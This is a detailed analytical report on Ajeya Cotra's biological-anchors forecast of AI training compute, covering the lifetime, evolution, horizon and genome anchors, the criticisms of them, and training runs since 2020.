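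Carlsmith ranks learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate, but he does not think ignorance about how the brain learns is by itself a reason to assume that learning needs more compute. That seems right. The learning mechanisms whose compute can be estimated multiply the compute estimate by factors between two and a few hundred, and the larger factors are relative to the lowest estimate, one FLOP per spike.

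### Cotra's adjustment and Byrnes's objection

Cotra multiplied the 1e24 FLOP estimate by about 1,000, to 1e27, because technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterpart and current algorithms need more data than people do. She then ruled out very low values, which raised the median to about 1e28, and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. According to Epoch AI, one reason was that the anchor implied a very substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 1e23 FLOP, would produce transformative AI. If a result worth trillions of dollars could be bought for around $10 million, somebody would probably have bought it already.

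Byrnes argued in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021) that the anchor should be taken more seriously if human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's deep neural networks, that people could understand, and that someone will eventually work out. He did not quite believe this premise, but he wanted to know what would follow from it.

In that case the market argument fails, because nobody can buy a training run for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Evidence about how much data neural networks need is also no longer persuasive, since an algorithm like the brain's should learn from about as much experience as a brain does. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than roughly 25% likely, that full training would then cost less than $10 million.

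His most interesting objection is that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. He estimated that hardware running at 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, against 20 watts for the brain, so the conversion into FLOP already makes the machine 10,000 times less efficient. Adding another factor of 1,000 because machines are worse than nature would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense. He later marked the hardware figure as doubtful, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

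The objection is right about hardware, but it doesn't address the rest of Cotra's factor, which accounts for the algorithms of 2020 needing far more experience than a person. Byrnes removes that part by assuming a better algorithm, while Cotra defined her *C* for the algorithms of 2020, so they were mostly answering different questions.

He also guesses that the factor will turn out to be well below one. A brain might use 30 neurons to send a wave of activity around a loop, while a program can produce the same rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine function. Simulating the neurons would be like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. The same argument supports an *F* far below the compute needed to simulate neurons, so using it both to choose a low *F* and to shrink *L* would count it twice.

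If Byrnes's condition holds, developers could already afford the 1e24 FLOP run, so the date depends on how long it takes someone to find the algorithm and then turn it into a product. He estimated that turning it into a product would take under ten years. Deep learning took seven years to go from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, and he guessed that a new method would need three to six, because much of the money, hardware and expertise would carry over. A higher *F* would matter here only if it made the run unaffordable, as 2e30 FLOP would.

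### Thirty years of learning in a few months

A computer could go through a human lifetime of learning in months. AlphaStar's training used 1e23 FLOP in 14 days, so Byrnes estimated that the 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime would take 140 days at the same pace, or about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. This works only if a brain-like algorithm can be spread over as many chips as AlphaStar's training was. An AI Impacts estimate of the brain's internal communication suggested that supercomputers around 2015 could not quite keep up with a brain in real time. Byrnes replied that most connections in the brain are short, so if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay within one chip.

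One commenter on Byrnes's post thought he was worrying about the wrong thing, because developers can run thousands of learners in parallel instead of speeding up one. Byrnes then imagined ten copies of an eight-year-old's brain, each doing something different, such as reading about trucks for an hour, watching a baking show or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether the developer could merge what they learned into a single brain, as if it had done all ten things in turn.

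Byrnes had assumed, as the worst case, that copies of a brain-like algorithm couldn't learn separately and then merge what they had learned. A commenter pointed out that animals can't split and merge, so their learning one thing at a time isn't evidence that their algorithm requires it. Averaging over more experience should also give a better estimate of how to change each synapse. Byrnes accepted that merging would help, but he didn't know whether it would cut thirty years of learning to fifteen or to two. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

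This dispute is mostly about calendar time. Running ten learners for three years each takes the same 1e24 FLOP as running one for thirty years. The total rises only if the learners learn the same things as each other, and the commenter conceded that beyond a certain number of parallel examples the extra compute is wasted.

Another commenter asked why anyone should expect the algorithm to be understandable, or expect researchers to find it before some other route to advanced AI succeeds. Byrnes answered that he was only arguing from those assumptions to the conclusion. If the algorithm were hopelessly complicated, he said, researchers would need an automated search to find it, and the compute for that search would be much harder to predict. A forecast would then have to include the compute needed to find what a newborn inherits.

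### Training runs that have passed 1e24

Developers have since used far more compute than the unadjusted anchor. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP in 2022, and Epoch AI's estimates for leading training runs from 2023 to 2025 range from about 2e25 to 5e26 FLOP, or 20 to 500 times the lifetime figure at 1e15 FLOP/s.

The systems from these runs can outdo most people at some tasks, but none has changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The most recent ones could still do so. But a run at 2e25 FLOP took place in 2023, and three years is long enough to conclude from it that 1e24 FLOP was too low a guess for the methods developers use. This isn't evidence against Byrnes's version, since none of these runs used the algorithm he has in mind.

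Cotra's adjusted median of 1e28 is harder to judge because she defined it for 2020 algorithms, and later runs used better ones. At her assumed rate of improvement, a run of 5e26 in 2025 would equal about 2e27 to 3e27 with 2020 algorithms, still short of the median. At the threefold yearly improvement that Astral Codex Ten reports, five years would multiply the run by about 240, to 1.2e29, well past the median. Whether the adjusted anchor has already failed depends on which rate is right for the kind of learning that matters.

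These training runs do not settle *F*, because they test the unadjusted hypothesis and the value of *F* together. Only someone already certain of the hypothesis could conclude that, since 5e26 FLOP was not enough, *F* must be above 5e17 FLOP/s. An *F* of 1e15 FLOP/s fits the results if current training is at least 500 times less efficient than childhood learning, which is easy to believe of systems trained on text that would take a person thousands of years to read. An *F* of 2e21 FLOP/s also fits, because it implies a lifetime total 4,000 times larger than the largest of these runs. Evidence about *F* has to come from what trained systems can do and how many FLOP/s they use while doing it.

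## The compute spent by evolution

Lifetime compute leaves out whatever the newborn brain already has, which, as far as we know, came only from natural selection. Cotra's largest anchor therefore counts the computation done by all animal nervous systems, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. The hypothesis is that developers' architectures and training algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection, so training a transformative system would take about as much compute as evolution used.

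### From worms to 1e41 FLOP

The estimate is a product of three numbers:

$$E = t \times N \times r$$

Here *t* is the time in seconds since the first neurons evolved, *N* is the number of animals alive at any moment, and *r* is the FLOP/s of the average animal's nervous system.

Cotra took *t* from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of species diverged, which puts the origin of animals about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16. (She also speaks of a billion years, or 3e16 seconds, but the difference is small at this level of precision.)

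For *N* and *r* she used nematodes, the tiny roundworms that include *C. elegans*. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive today, and she took the middle value, 1e21. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per synapse per second. The result is

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{worms} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

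Worms seem a reasonable choice of average because the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, while there were far fewer humans for most of their history. The 7 billion humans alive when Cotra wrote did about 7e24 FLOP/s between them, nearly as much as the worms' 1e25. But according to Epoch AI, only roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. Even if each of them had lived for thirty years and done 1e24 FLOP, the total would be 1e35, a millionth of the evolution figure.

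Cotra made 1e41 the median of a wide distribution with a long tail towards lower values. She spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

### The figure of 1e45

Cotra's section on evolution gives 1e41 FLOP both as the result of the multiplication and as the median. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten article on how her forecast fared gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, ten thousand times more, a figure that does not appear in her section. He describes it as the number of calculations in all the brains of all animals, which is also what Cotra's 1e41 refers to. A passage from the same blog, which an unofficial archive files under *Moore’s Law*, has 1e43, so both of the higher figures may be mistakes.

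In their collection of criticisms of the anchor, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil reached an estimate of 1e45 by starting from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. That estimate is of a different quantity. Alexander may have had it in mind, but nothing in his article confirms this.

### What complex neurons do to the total

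Human neurons contribute so little to the evolution estimate that making them more complex hardly changes it. If a human brain needed 3e17 FLOP/s, the figure from the Branch-ELM model of the rat cell, all the people who ever lived would account for 3e37 FLOP, or 0.03% of the total. Even at the 2e21 FLOP/s of the seven-layer network, they would account for about 2e41 FLOP, which would triple the total, an increase of only half an order of magnitude.

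Other mammals also have cortical neurons and have existed for much longer. Suppose 1e11 mouse-sized mammals were alive at any time during the past 200 million years, or 6e15 seconds. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a human, so 1e12 FLOP/s is a comparable allowance. Together they would have done 6e38 FLOP, less than 1% of the total. If their neurons needed ten times more compute, they would add about 6%. If they needed 300 times more, the increase Branch-ELM implies for the human brain, the total would roughly triple. Only the seven-layer network's two-million-fold increase would raise the total by several orders of magnitude, and smaller models of the same cell already need less compute than that network.

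By contrast, a mechanism common to all neurons would raise *r* for the worms. If worm neurons take ten times more arithmetic than Cotra assumed, the evolution estimate rises to 1e42.

Her 10,000 FLOP/s is a very low allowance. It comes to about 33 FLOP/s for each of the worm's 302 neurons, whereas the simplest model in Izhikevich's comparison takes 5,000. It also follows the rule of one operation per arriving spike, but most of the worm's neurons don't spike, so a program has to keep updating the synapses at some fixed rate. The total depends heavily on how the program models the worm:

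| Model of the worm's nervous system | FLOP/s per worm | Evolution compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's allowance | 1e4 | 1e41 |
| 7,500 synapses, each updated 100 times per second | 7.5e5 | 8e42 |
| 302 integrate-and-fire neurons, without synapses | 1.5e6 | 2e43 |
| 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons of one compartment each, without synapses | 3.6e8 | 4e45 |

The last row probably includes far more detail than the worm's behaviour requires. The second row may also be too high, since a worm that crawls slowly might not need a hundred updates per second. There is little evidence to choose between the rows, since even Zhao's team could check only five of its worm neurons against recordings. Nobody seems to have fitted a small input-output model to a worm neuron, as Spieler and colleagues did for the rat cell.

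### Which animals belong in the count

Alexander's claim that the anchor is right to treat every animal except nematodes as a rounding error is doubtful, because insects may do more computation than nematodes. A fruit fly has around 50 million synapses, so at Cotra's rate of about one operation per synapse per second it does 5e7 FLOP/s. If 1e18 such insects are alive at any time, they do 5e25 FLOP/s, five times as much as the nematodes. Including insects could raise the total by an order of magnitude, but mammals would still have a small share.

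A more common complaint is that worms had nothing to do with how humans evolved. According to the passage in the *Moore's Law* archive, nematodes eating one another have little in common with researchers trying to build AI. Most worms that lived in the past 500 million years were also not ancestors of humans, so what their nervous systems did cannot have shaped the human brain.

Cotra uses worms to represent early ancestors, which she assumes were similarly small and numerous. On that reading, the objection lowers the estimate less than it seems to. Even if only the first 100 million years count, the total is 1e25 FLOP/s × 3e15 seconds, or 3e40 FLOP. The population figure is harder to defend, because selection acts within a species, and no single species would have included all 1e21 animals. If the ancestors of humans made up one in a million of the small animals alive at the time, the total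 falls to 3e34 FLOP.

The right count depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to know how much neural activity took place on the way to humans should include all animals. One who wants to know how much of evolution's search a developer would have to repeat should leave out animals that had no influence on the result, though predators and prey outside the human line had some influence.

### The missing environment

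Cotra's estimate does not include the compute needed to simulate the world that neurons respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compared the problem with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. He thought the error could be many orders of magnitude, but he didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His examples included the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

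Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied FLOP/s figures like these by 1e16 seconds, which gives 5e27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4e29 for a simulation of the atmosphere. Both are negligible next to 1e41, but the Minecraft figure is for one world, which doesn't have room for 1e21 animals.

A commenter on Sempere's post started with an amount of compute for the environment and estimated how detailed a simulation it would allow. If the neurons take 1e25 FLOP/s, adding 4e24 for the environment gives a total that still rounds to 1e25. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so 4e24 FLOP/s is nearly 1e10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on each side would get about 1e12 FLOP/s, roughly what a high-end graphics card supplies, and the commenter thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. Developers could also simulate a smaller planet and use less compute on empty areas.

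Sempere was not convinced, because things move between squares, so the squares have to exchange data, and a world simulated only where there are animals might not stay consistent. Another commenter pointed out that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, for example with their immune systems. Splitting the world into neurons and environment puts this problem-solving in the environment, where a physics engine would not reproduce it.

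The estimate also changes a great deal if the compute is divided by animal. Each worm then gets only a few thousand FLOP/s for everything it senses. Giving each one a modest graphics card of 1e11 FLOP/s would take 1e32 FLOP/s, or 1e48 FLOP over the whole period. The commenter replied that the worms don't matter much, and that a graphics card for each human-sized creature would be enough. That may be true, but someone who leaves the worms out of the environment should also leave them out of the neuron count, which lowers the original 1e41.

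Elsewhere in her report, Cotra argued that environments are unlikely to account for most of the compute. Agents that play video games use about as much compute as the games themselves, and she saw no reason for the compute used by environments to grow faster than the compute used by agents. This is good evidence about training AI systems in general, but weaker evidence about a rerun of evolution, where the creatures are tiny and their environment is complicated.

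At the far extreme, the blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating molecules, because evolution changes DNA. It allows one FLOP per second for each atom in 1e10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and reaches 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider one FLOP per atom far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. The estimate mainly illustrates that the compute spent by evolution, like the compute needed to emulate a brain, has no upper limit until someone chooses a level of detail.

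### An estimate from sunlight

Energy gives a way to bound evolution's compute without counting animals. Erdil started with the roughly 4e24 joules that the Earth takes in and radiates back to space each year. By Landauer's principle, at 3 kelvin (about the temperature of outer space), this is enough to erase 1e47 bits. He then made four deductions, in orders of magnitude:

1. Two to three, because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
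2. Four to five, because physical systems work far above Landauer's limit.
3. Two to three, because most of the energy did not go into evolution.
4. Two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

This left about 1e36 FLOP per year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body, and then with that of the brain alone. They reasoned that humans turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground, so both conversions should still give an upper bound. Their results, in FLOP, were:

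| Energy conversion | Low estimate | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Human body | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |
| Human brain | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |

The two upper bounds from human energy use are slightly below Cotra's 1e41, and the best guesses are more than a thousand times below it. But the method Ahuja and Schmidt describe produces a far larger number. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5e13 FLOP per joule, and a billion years of the Earth's energy is 4e33 joules, so the total is 2e47 FLOP. Something else in their model must reduce this by a factor of about three million, perhaps an assumption that very little of the energy reached nervous systems. Their text does not justify such a factor, and the result depends on it. They published the work as an unpolished draft after about two months of part-time research.

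Their conversion also makes the estimate depend on human neurons. Cotra's total hardly depends on the running cost *F*, but theirs is proportional to it, because they divide *F* by the brain's power to get FLOP per joule. If a discovery about cortical neurons multiplied *F* by ten, the estimate from brain energy would also rise tenfold, even if the discovery didn't apply to worms.

### Whether evolution was lucky

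All these estimates describe one successful run of evolution. Even if intelligent life almost never evolves, anyone asking how much compute it took must live on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that another run with the same compute would succeed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

Erdil tried to put a size on it, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which life has to pass several very unlikely "hard steps" in order. Hanson's middle scenario has about six steps and one rapidly expanding civilisation for every 1e20 planets. If a developer had to simulate all those planets to get one success, the compute would be 1e61 FLOP. But running one simulation for longer is much more efficient than running many side by side. With *n* hard steps, as long as success remains unlikely,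 the chance of finishing within a time *T* grows roughly as

$$P \propto T^{\,n}$$

so raising the chance by a factor of 1e20 takes a run that is $10^{20/n}$ times longer. For six steps that is about 2,000 times longer. Hanson's plausible range is 3 to 12 steps, which gives a factor between about 5 million and 50. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor somewhere between 1e41 and 1e47.

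He also argued that no correction was needed, because hard steps should be about equally spaced on average, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. The abilities that set humans apart appeared within the past 10 million years, so none of them was likely to be a hard step. This argument depends on Hanson's model, and any particular gap could be much shorter or longer than the average. Clever animals outside the human line, such as octopuses, are better evidence, since our existence didn't depend on their evolving intelligence. They suggest that evolving a good brain is not rare once animals exist, but they do not show the same for language or science.

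### When AI would need this much

Despite the possible additions, forecasters usually treat 1e41 FLOP as a generous upper estimate. Cotra put about 90% on that much compute or less being enough with 2020 algorithms, though she thought 75% was also defensible. Population sizes in evolution depended on the available food and space, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Selection for better brains was also noisy, because an animal with a slightly better brain could still die of something unrelated. Developers can choose the population size and design a cleaner test.

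Trained systems support her view. The worms would get through AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP in a hundredth of a second, and GPT-4's estimated 2e25 in two seconds. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, such systems should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons. (The comparison flatters developers somewhat, since GPT-4 learned from text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced.)

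For a developer to need 1e41 FLOP, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Advanced AI requires some ability, such as learning a new skill from little experience, that training on ordinary tasks does not produce.
2. Researchers cannot work out how brains do it, or get a system to pick it up from human data.
3. The only remaining method is a search from a very primitive starting point, and gradient descent makes it no more efficient than mutation and selection.
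4. Most of what evolution spent was necessary for the result.

The third condition is especially implausible. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what each generation of animals learns is lost when they die, leaving only a small shift in the balance of inherited traits. Training a neural network, by contrast, keeps the result of every step. Most of the 1e41 FLOP went into running animals whose learning was then lost, and a developer has no reason to repeat that.

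The first condition is more plausible, because people learn from much less data than current systems. But finding that ability could still take little compute. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *why is neuron count of human brain relevant to ai timelines* argues that most of the human brain learns its connection strengths during a lifetime, in a way not very different from how AI systems train. If so, a developer would only need to find the learning method and the starting arrangement.

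Eliezer Yudkowsky has long criticized forecasts based on the brain. According to *Bio Anchors*, another entry in the unofficial archive of Alexander's blog, he thinks that if any biological quantity is the right guide to the compute needed for training, it lies between the compute used by evolution, which finds good things by blind chance, and that used in a childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. He expects new methods to move AI training towards the childhood end of this range. By Cotra's figures, the range runs from 1e24 FLOP for a childhood to 1e41 FLOP for evolution.

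## From the cost of running a brain-sized model to the cost of training it

Cotra gave lifetime and evolution compute a combined weight of only 15%. She gave another 75% to four anchors that start from *F*, the compute needed to run the brain. For these, she imagined an AI model of about the brain's size and estimated how much experience a developer would have to train it on.

In three of the four, a larger model needs both more compute per second of experience and more seconds of experience, so an increase in *F* raises the training compute in two ways.

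### The training formula

Cotra estimates the training compute *C* as

$$C = M \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- *M* is the arithmetic the model does per subjective second, in FLOP. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words per second, so for a language model it is the time needed for three or four words, however fast the hardware runs.
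- *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse.
- *P* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model.
- *K* and *α* describe how the amount of data grows with the model. The product $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, each of length *H*. Her central value for *α* is about 0.8, and she uses 1,700 for *K* in an example.

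She writes *F* for *M*, but this report uses *F* only for the compute needed to run the brain. She centres *M* on 1e16, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected the networks of 2020 to be less efficient than neurons.

To estimate *P*, she looked at existing networks, which typically do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying these gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, fairly high in the range, because developers want few parameters so that they need less data.

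For a task with a horizon of 8.8 hours, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The model does 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so it has 1e16 / 30, or about 3e14, parameters. That is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.
2. It needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14, examples, roughly two per parameter.
3. Each example lasts about 32,000 seconds, so the model needs 2e19 seconds of experience, or more than 600 billion years.
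4. At 1e16 FLOP per second of experience, training takes 2e35 FLOP.

Her published median for tasks of this length is 3e34, about a seventh as much. The two figures can differ because she drew the inputs from ranges instead of multiplying single values.

### Short, medium and long tasks

The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She found everything from one subjective second to several years plausible, and divided the range into three anchors:

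| Anchor | Range of *H* | Middle value | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 |

Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip, since she describes the three ranges as equally wide. Epoch AI also starts it at 12 days. Its summary gives somewhat different medians for the short and long anchors (1e32 and 1e37), perhaps because Epoch AI used another version of the draft.

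Answering customer service calls is a short-horizon task. A model trained for it mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and how well it predicts the next word is enough to measure its progress.

The argument for long horizons starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Hand-written learning algorithms are less efficient than that, so developers would need meta-learning, which means training a model to develop its own, better way of learning. Evolution selected for this ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so a model might need a similar amount of experience before developers could tell whether it learns better than another.

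Cotra also lists ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a good step immediately instead of waiting for the result, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-range habits are so simple that a model can learn them from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota system played matches of about 20 minutes but trained with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

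Most real tasks mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her sketches, a share *q* of the training data goes to behaviour that lasts one second, the same share of what remains goes to behaviour that lasts ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. With *q* at 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. With *q* at 0.2, it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody knows which value of *q* is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty carries over fully to *C*.

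She tried the formula on a problem that nobody had solved in 2020, which was to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse in size. The answer was 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic price, so it did not surprise her that nobody had done it. (Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, which would give 4e26. The result she reports fits 3e9.)

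### The genome anchor

Evolution searched through genomes, which are compact descriptions that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains. For the genome anchor, Cotra therefore sets *P* to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome, but keeps *M* at 1e16 because the finished model still has to run at the brain's scale. The horizon is one to 32 years. The median is 3e33 FLOP, far less than the long-horizon anchor's 1e38, because the model has 400,000 times fewer parameters and so needs far fewer examples.

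Taken literally, this requires a strange network in which each parameter takes part in about 1e7 FLOP per second, compared with at most 1,000 in ordinary networks. She was quite sceptical that researchers could design one within a few years, because such a design would save so much computation that they would probably have used it already.

She found another reading more convincing, in which a developer might train an ordinary network mostly on short tasks and the size of the genome might indicate how many long examples it also needs. But she had evidence against this reading too. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so training a model to learn video games quickly should have taken only 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8, or 2.7e23, FLOP. That would have cost under $3 million, and researchers had tried various approaches without success.

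### How strongly each anchor depends on *F*

Because *P* is proportional to *M*, and *M* is proportional to *F*, the three horizon anchors obey

$$C \propto F \times F^{\alpha} = F^{1.8}$$

The genome anchor fixes *P*, so *F* enters the calculation of *C* only once, as it does in the lifetime anchor. The table shows how *C* depends on *F* for all six anchors, along with Cotra's weights. The last two columns show how many times larger *C* becomes when *F* rises.

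| Anchor | Weight | Power of *F* | *F* rises tenfold | *F* rises a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1 | 10 | 1e6 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1.8 | 63 | 6e10 |
| Genome | 10% | 1 | 10 | 1e6 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 1.8 | 63 | 6e10 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1.8 | 63 | 6e10 |
| Evolution | 10% | near 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *C* is larger than all of these | 10% | none | – | – |

The evolution row assumes that only human neurons turn out to need more arithmetic. If the neurons of all mammals did, a million-fold increase in that arithmetic would multiply the total by several thousand.

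Cotra says that the model's FLOP per subjective second affects the training estimate twice, and that changing it by one order of magnitude changes the estimate by about two orders of magnitude. That figure of two is the power of 1.8, rounded. Neither she nor Epoch AI lists the other powers, but they follow from how she built each anchor. The value of *α* is less certain. If it were 0.6, a million-fold rise in *F* would multiply *C* by 4e9, and if it were 1, by 1e12.

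In the weighted average of the six anchors, a tenfold rise in *F* adds about 1.5 orders of magnitude to *C*. But once *F* passes about 5e16 FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's main range, the median of the long-horizon anchor passes 1e41 FLOP, the figure for all of evolution. A forecaster who agrees with Cotra that 1e41 is very probably enough has to treat it as an upper limit on *C*, however complicated neurons turn out to be.

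### More arithmetic without more parameters

The exponent of 1.8 applies only if the number of parameters grows with the arithmetic. It does in an ordinary artificial network, where each parameter accounts for a fixed amount of arithmetic. But a discovery about dendrites may raise the estimated FLOP needed to reproduce a neuron without raising the number of synapses to adjust.

For example, the Branch-ELM model of the rat cell has about 8,000 parameters, so 16 billion cortical neurons would have 1.3e14 between them, less than half of the 3e14 in Cotra's model. Running them all would still take 3e17 FLOP/s, 300 times her figure for the brain, because the program uses every parameter a thousand times per second. The number of training examples depends on *P*, so it would not rise, and training compute would go up 300-fold instead of the 29,000-fold that the power of 1.8 implies.

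She allows for such cases in principle. Her ratio of 30 is a rough empirical pattern, and she mentions Deep Blue, a chess computer that did an enormous amount of arithmetic with few learned parameters.

Training would need more data if the brain also learned quantities other than synaptic strengths. Tuning ion channels as well, as Kording suggested, would roughly double *P* and raise the number of examples by a factor of 1.7. Applying the full power of 1.8 to a finding about neurons requires an argument that the finding multiplies our estimates of both how many quantities the brain can adjust and how much it computes.

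### The correction for inefficient algorithms

Cotra set *M* above *F* partly because of a short investigation by Paul Christiano, who compared manufactured devices with the biological parts that do the same job. The devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy, and they took 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to make. A dialysis machine, for example, uses perhaps 170 watts on average over a week, while a pair of kidneys might use half a watt.

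Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes the resulting estimate as "~2.5 OOM worse, +/- 1 OOM" (orders of magnitude), which is a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. The medians in her report contain a smaller correction, since 1e16 is only one order of magnitude above her figure for the brain. The difference matters because the correction is raised to the same power of 1.8, so one order of magnitude in *M* multiplies *C* by 63, and two and a half would multiply it by about 30,000.

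According to the thread, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in 2026 that most of the reference points, such as dialysis machines, solar panels and the energy efficiency of the V100 chip, had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone who used them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same estimate. Scott Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

The criticism is serious because the formula needs a dated starting point. Cotra starts from the algorithms of 2020 and lets *C* fall as they improve. If someone had made the same correction starting in 2000, twenty years of progress at her assumed rate would have made *C* 100 to 1,000 times lower by 2020 than the value she starts from. The two starting points can't both be right. At the threefold yearly improvement that Astral Codex Ten reports for recent years, the two values would differ by a factor of billions.

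But the criticism applies only to *M*, not to the rest of the formula. She took the ratio of parameters to FLOP, and the growth of data with size, from the neural networks of the time. She also loosely checked her numbers against animals. They implied that the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what she saw, though it is hard to say what would have counted as inconsistent.

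The V100 comparison also has a problem like the one Byrnes saw in the lifetime anchor. The forecast already includes a chip's energy use in the price of hardware, so that energy use is no reason to think the model needs more FLOP.

### Counting the same inefficiency twice

A high estimate of *F* can already contain the correction. *F* assumes the right software, and the correction accounts for developers in 2020 not having it. But an estimate of *F* based on how much arithmetic an existing artificial network needs already includes the inefficiency of that network's software.

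The seven-layer network that imitates the rat neuron is the clearest case of double counting. It needs about a thousand times more arithmetic than Branch-ELM to imitate the same cell, so most of its arithmetic comes from the type of network. A forecaster who takes 2e21 FLOP/s from it as *F*, and then multiplies by ten because artificial networks are less efficient than neurons, counts the same inefficiency twice. In the horizon anchors, that factor of ten alone makes *C* 63 times larger.

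The estimate from EfficientNet, the image classifier that Carlsmith compared with the visual cortex, has the same problem on a smaller scale. His result of 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s is what a 2019 artificial network might need to do the brain's work, so it is closer to an estimate of *M* than of *F*. The correction makes more sense when applied to a count of arriving spikes, which doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's software.

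The correction also may not always raise the estimate. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that none of the many learning rules proposed since 1949 that a brain could use has clearly beaten backpropagation, the backward step in gradient descent. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". His suggestion is hard to accept as a general claim because current systems still need far more data than a person. But if Hinton were right about part of learning, one correction factor for all of *C* would be too crude.

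### Model size and training data since 2020

The assumed link between model size and training data has held up well. In 2022 DeepMind trained language models of many sizes and found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, the best ones were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after one of the models. It makes data proportional to size, so *α* is 1 and *C* grows with the square of the model's size.

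For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, Cotra's formula gives about 1.7 trillion training examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and the later Chinchilla rule gives 3.5 trillion, so her formula was closer to that rule than to the largest model she could observe.

The rule also matches her estimate at the scale of the brain. A model with 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 tokens, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 1e31 FLOP, her median for short horizons.

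In 2025 and 2026, two practices have made the compute needed to run a model a less reliable guide to the compute needed to train it. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than the rule suggests, because it costs less to run for millions of users. Many also build networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 15 for each parameter and nearly 500 for each active parameter.

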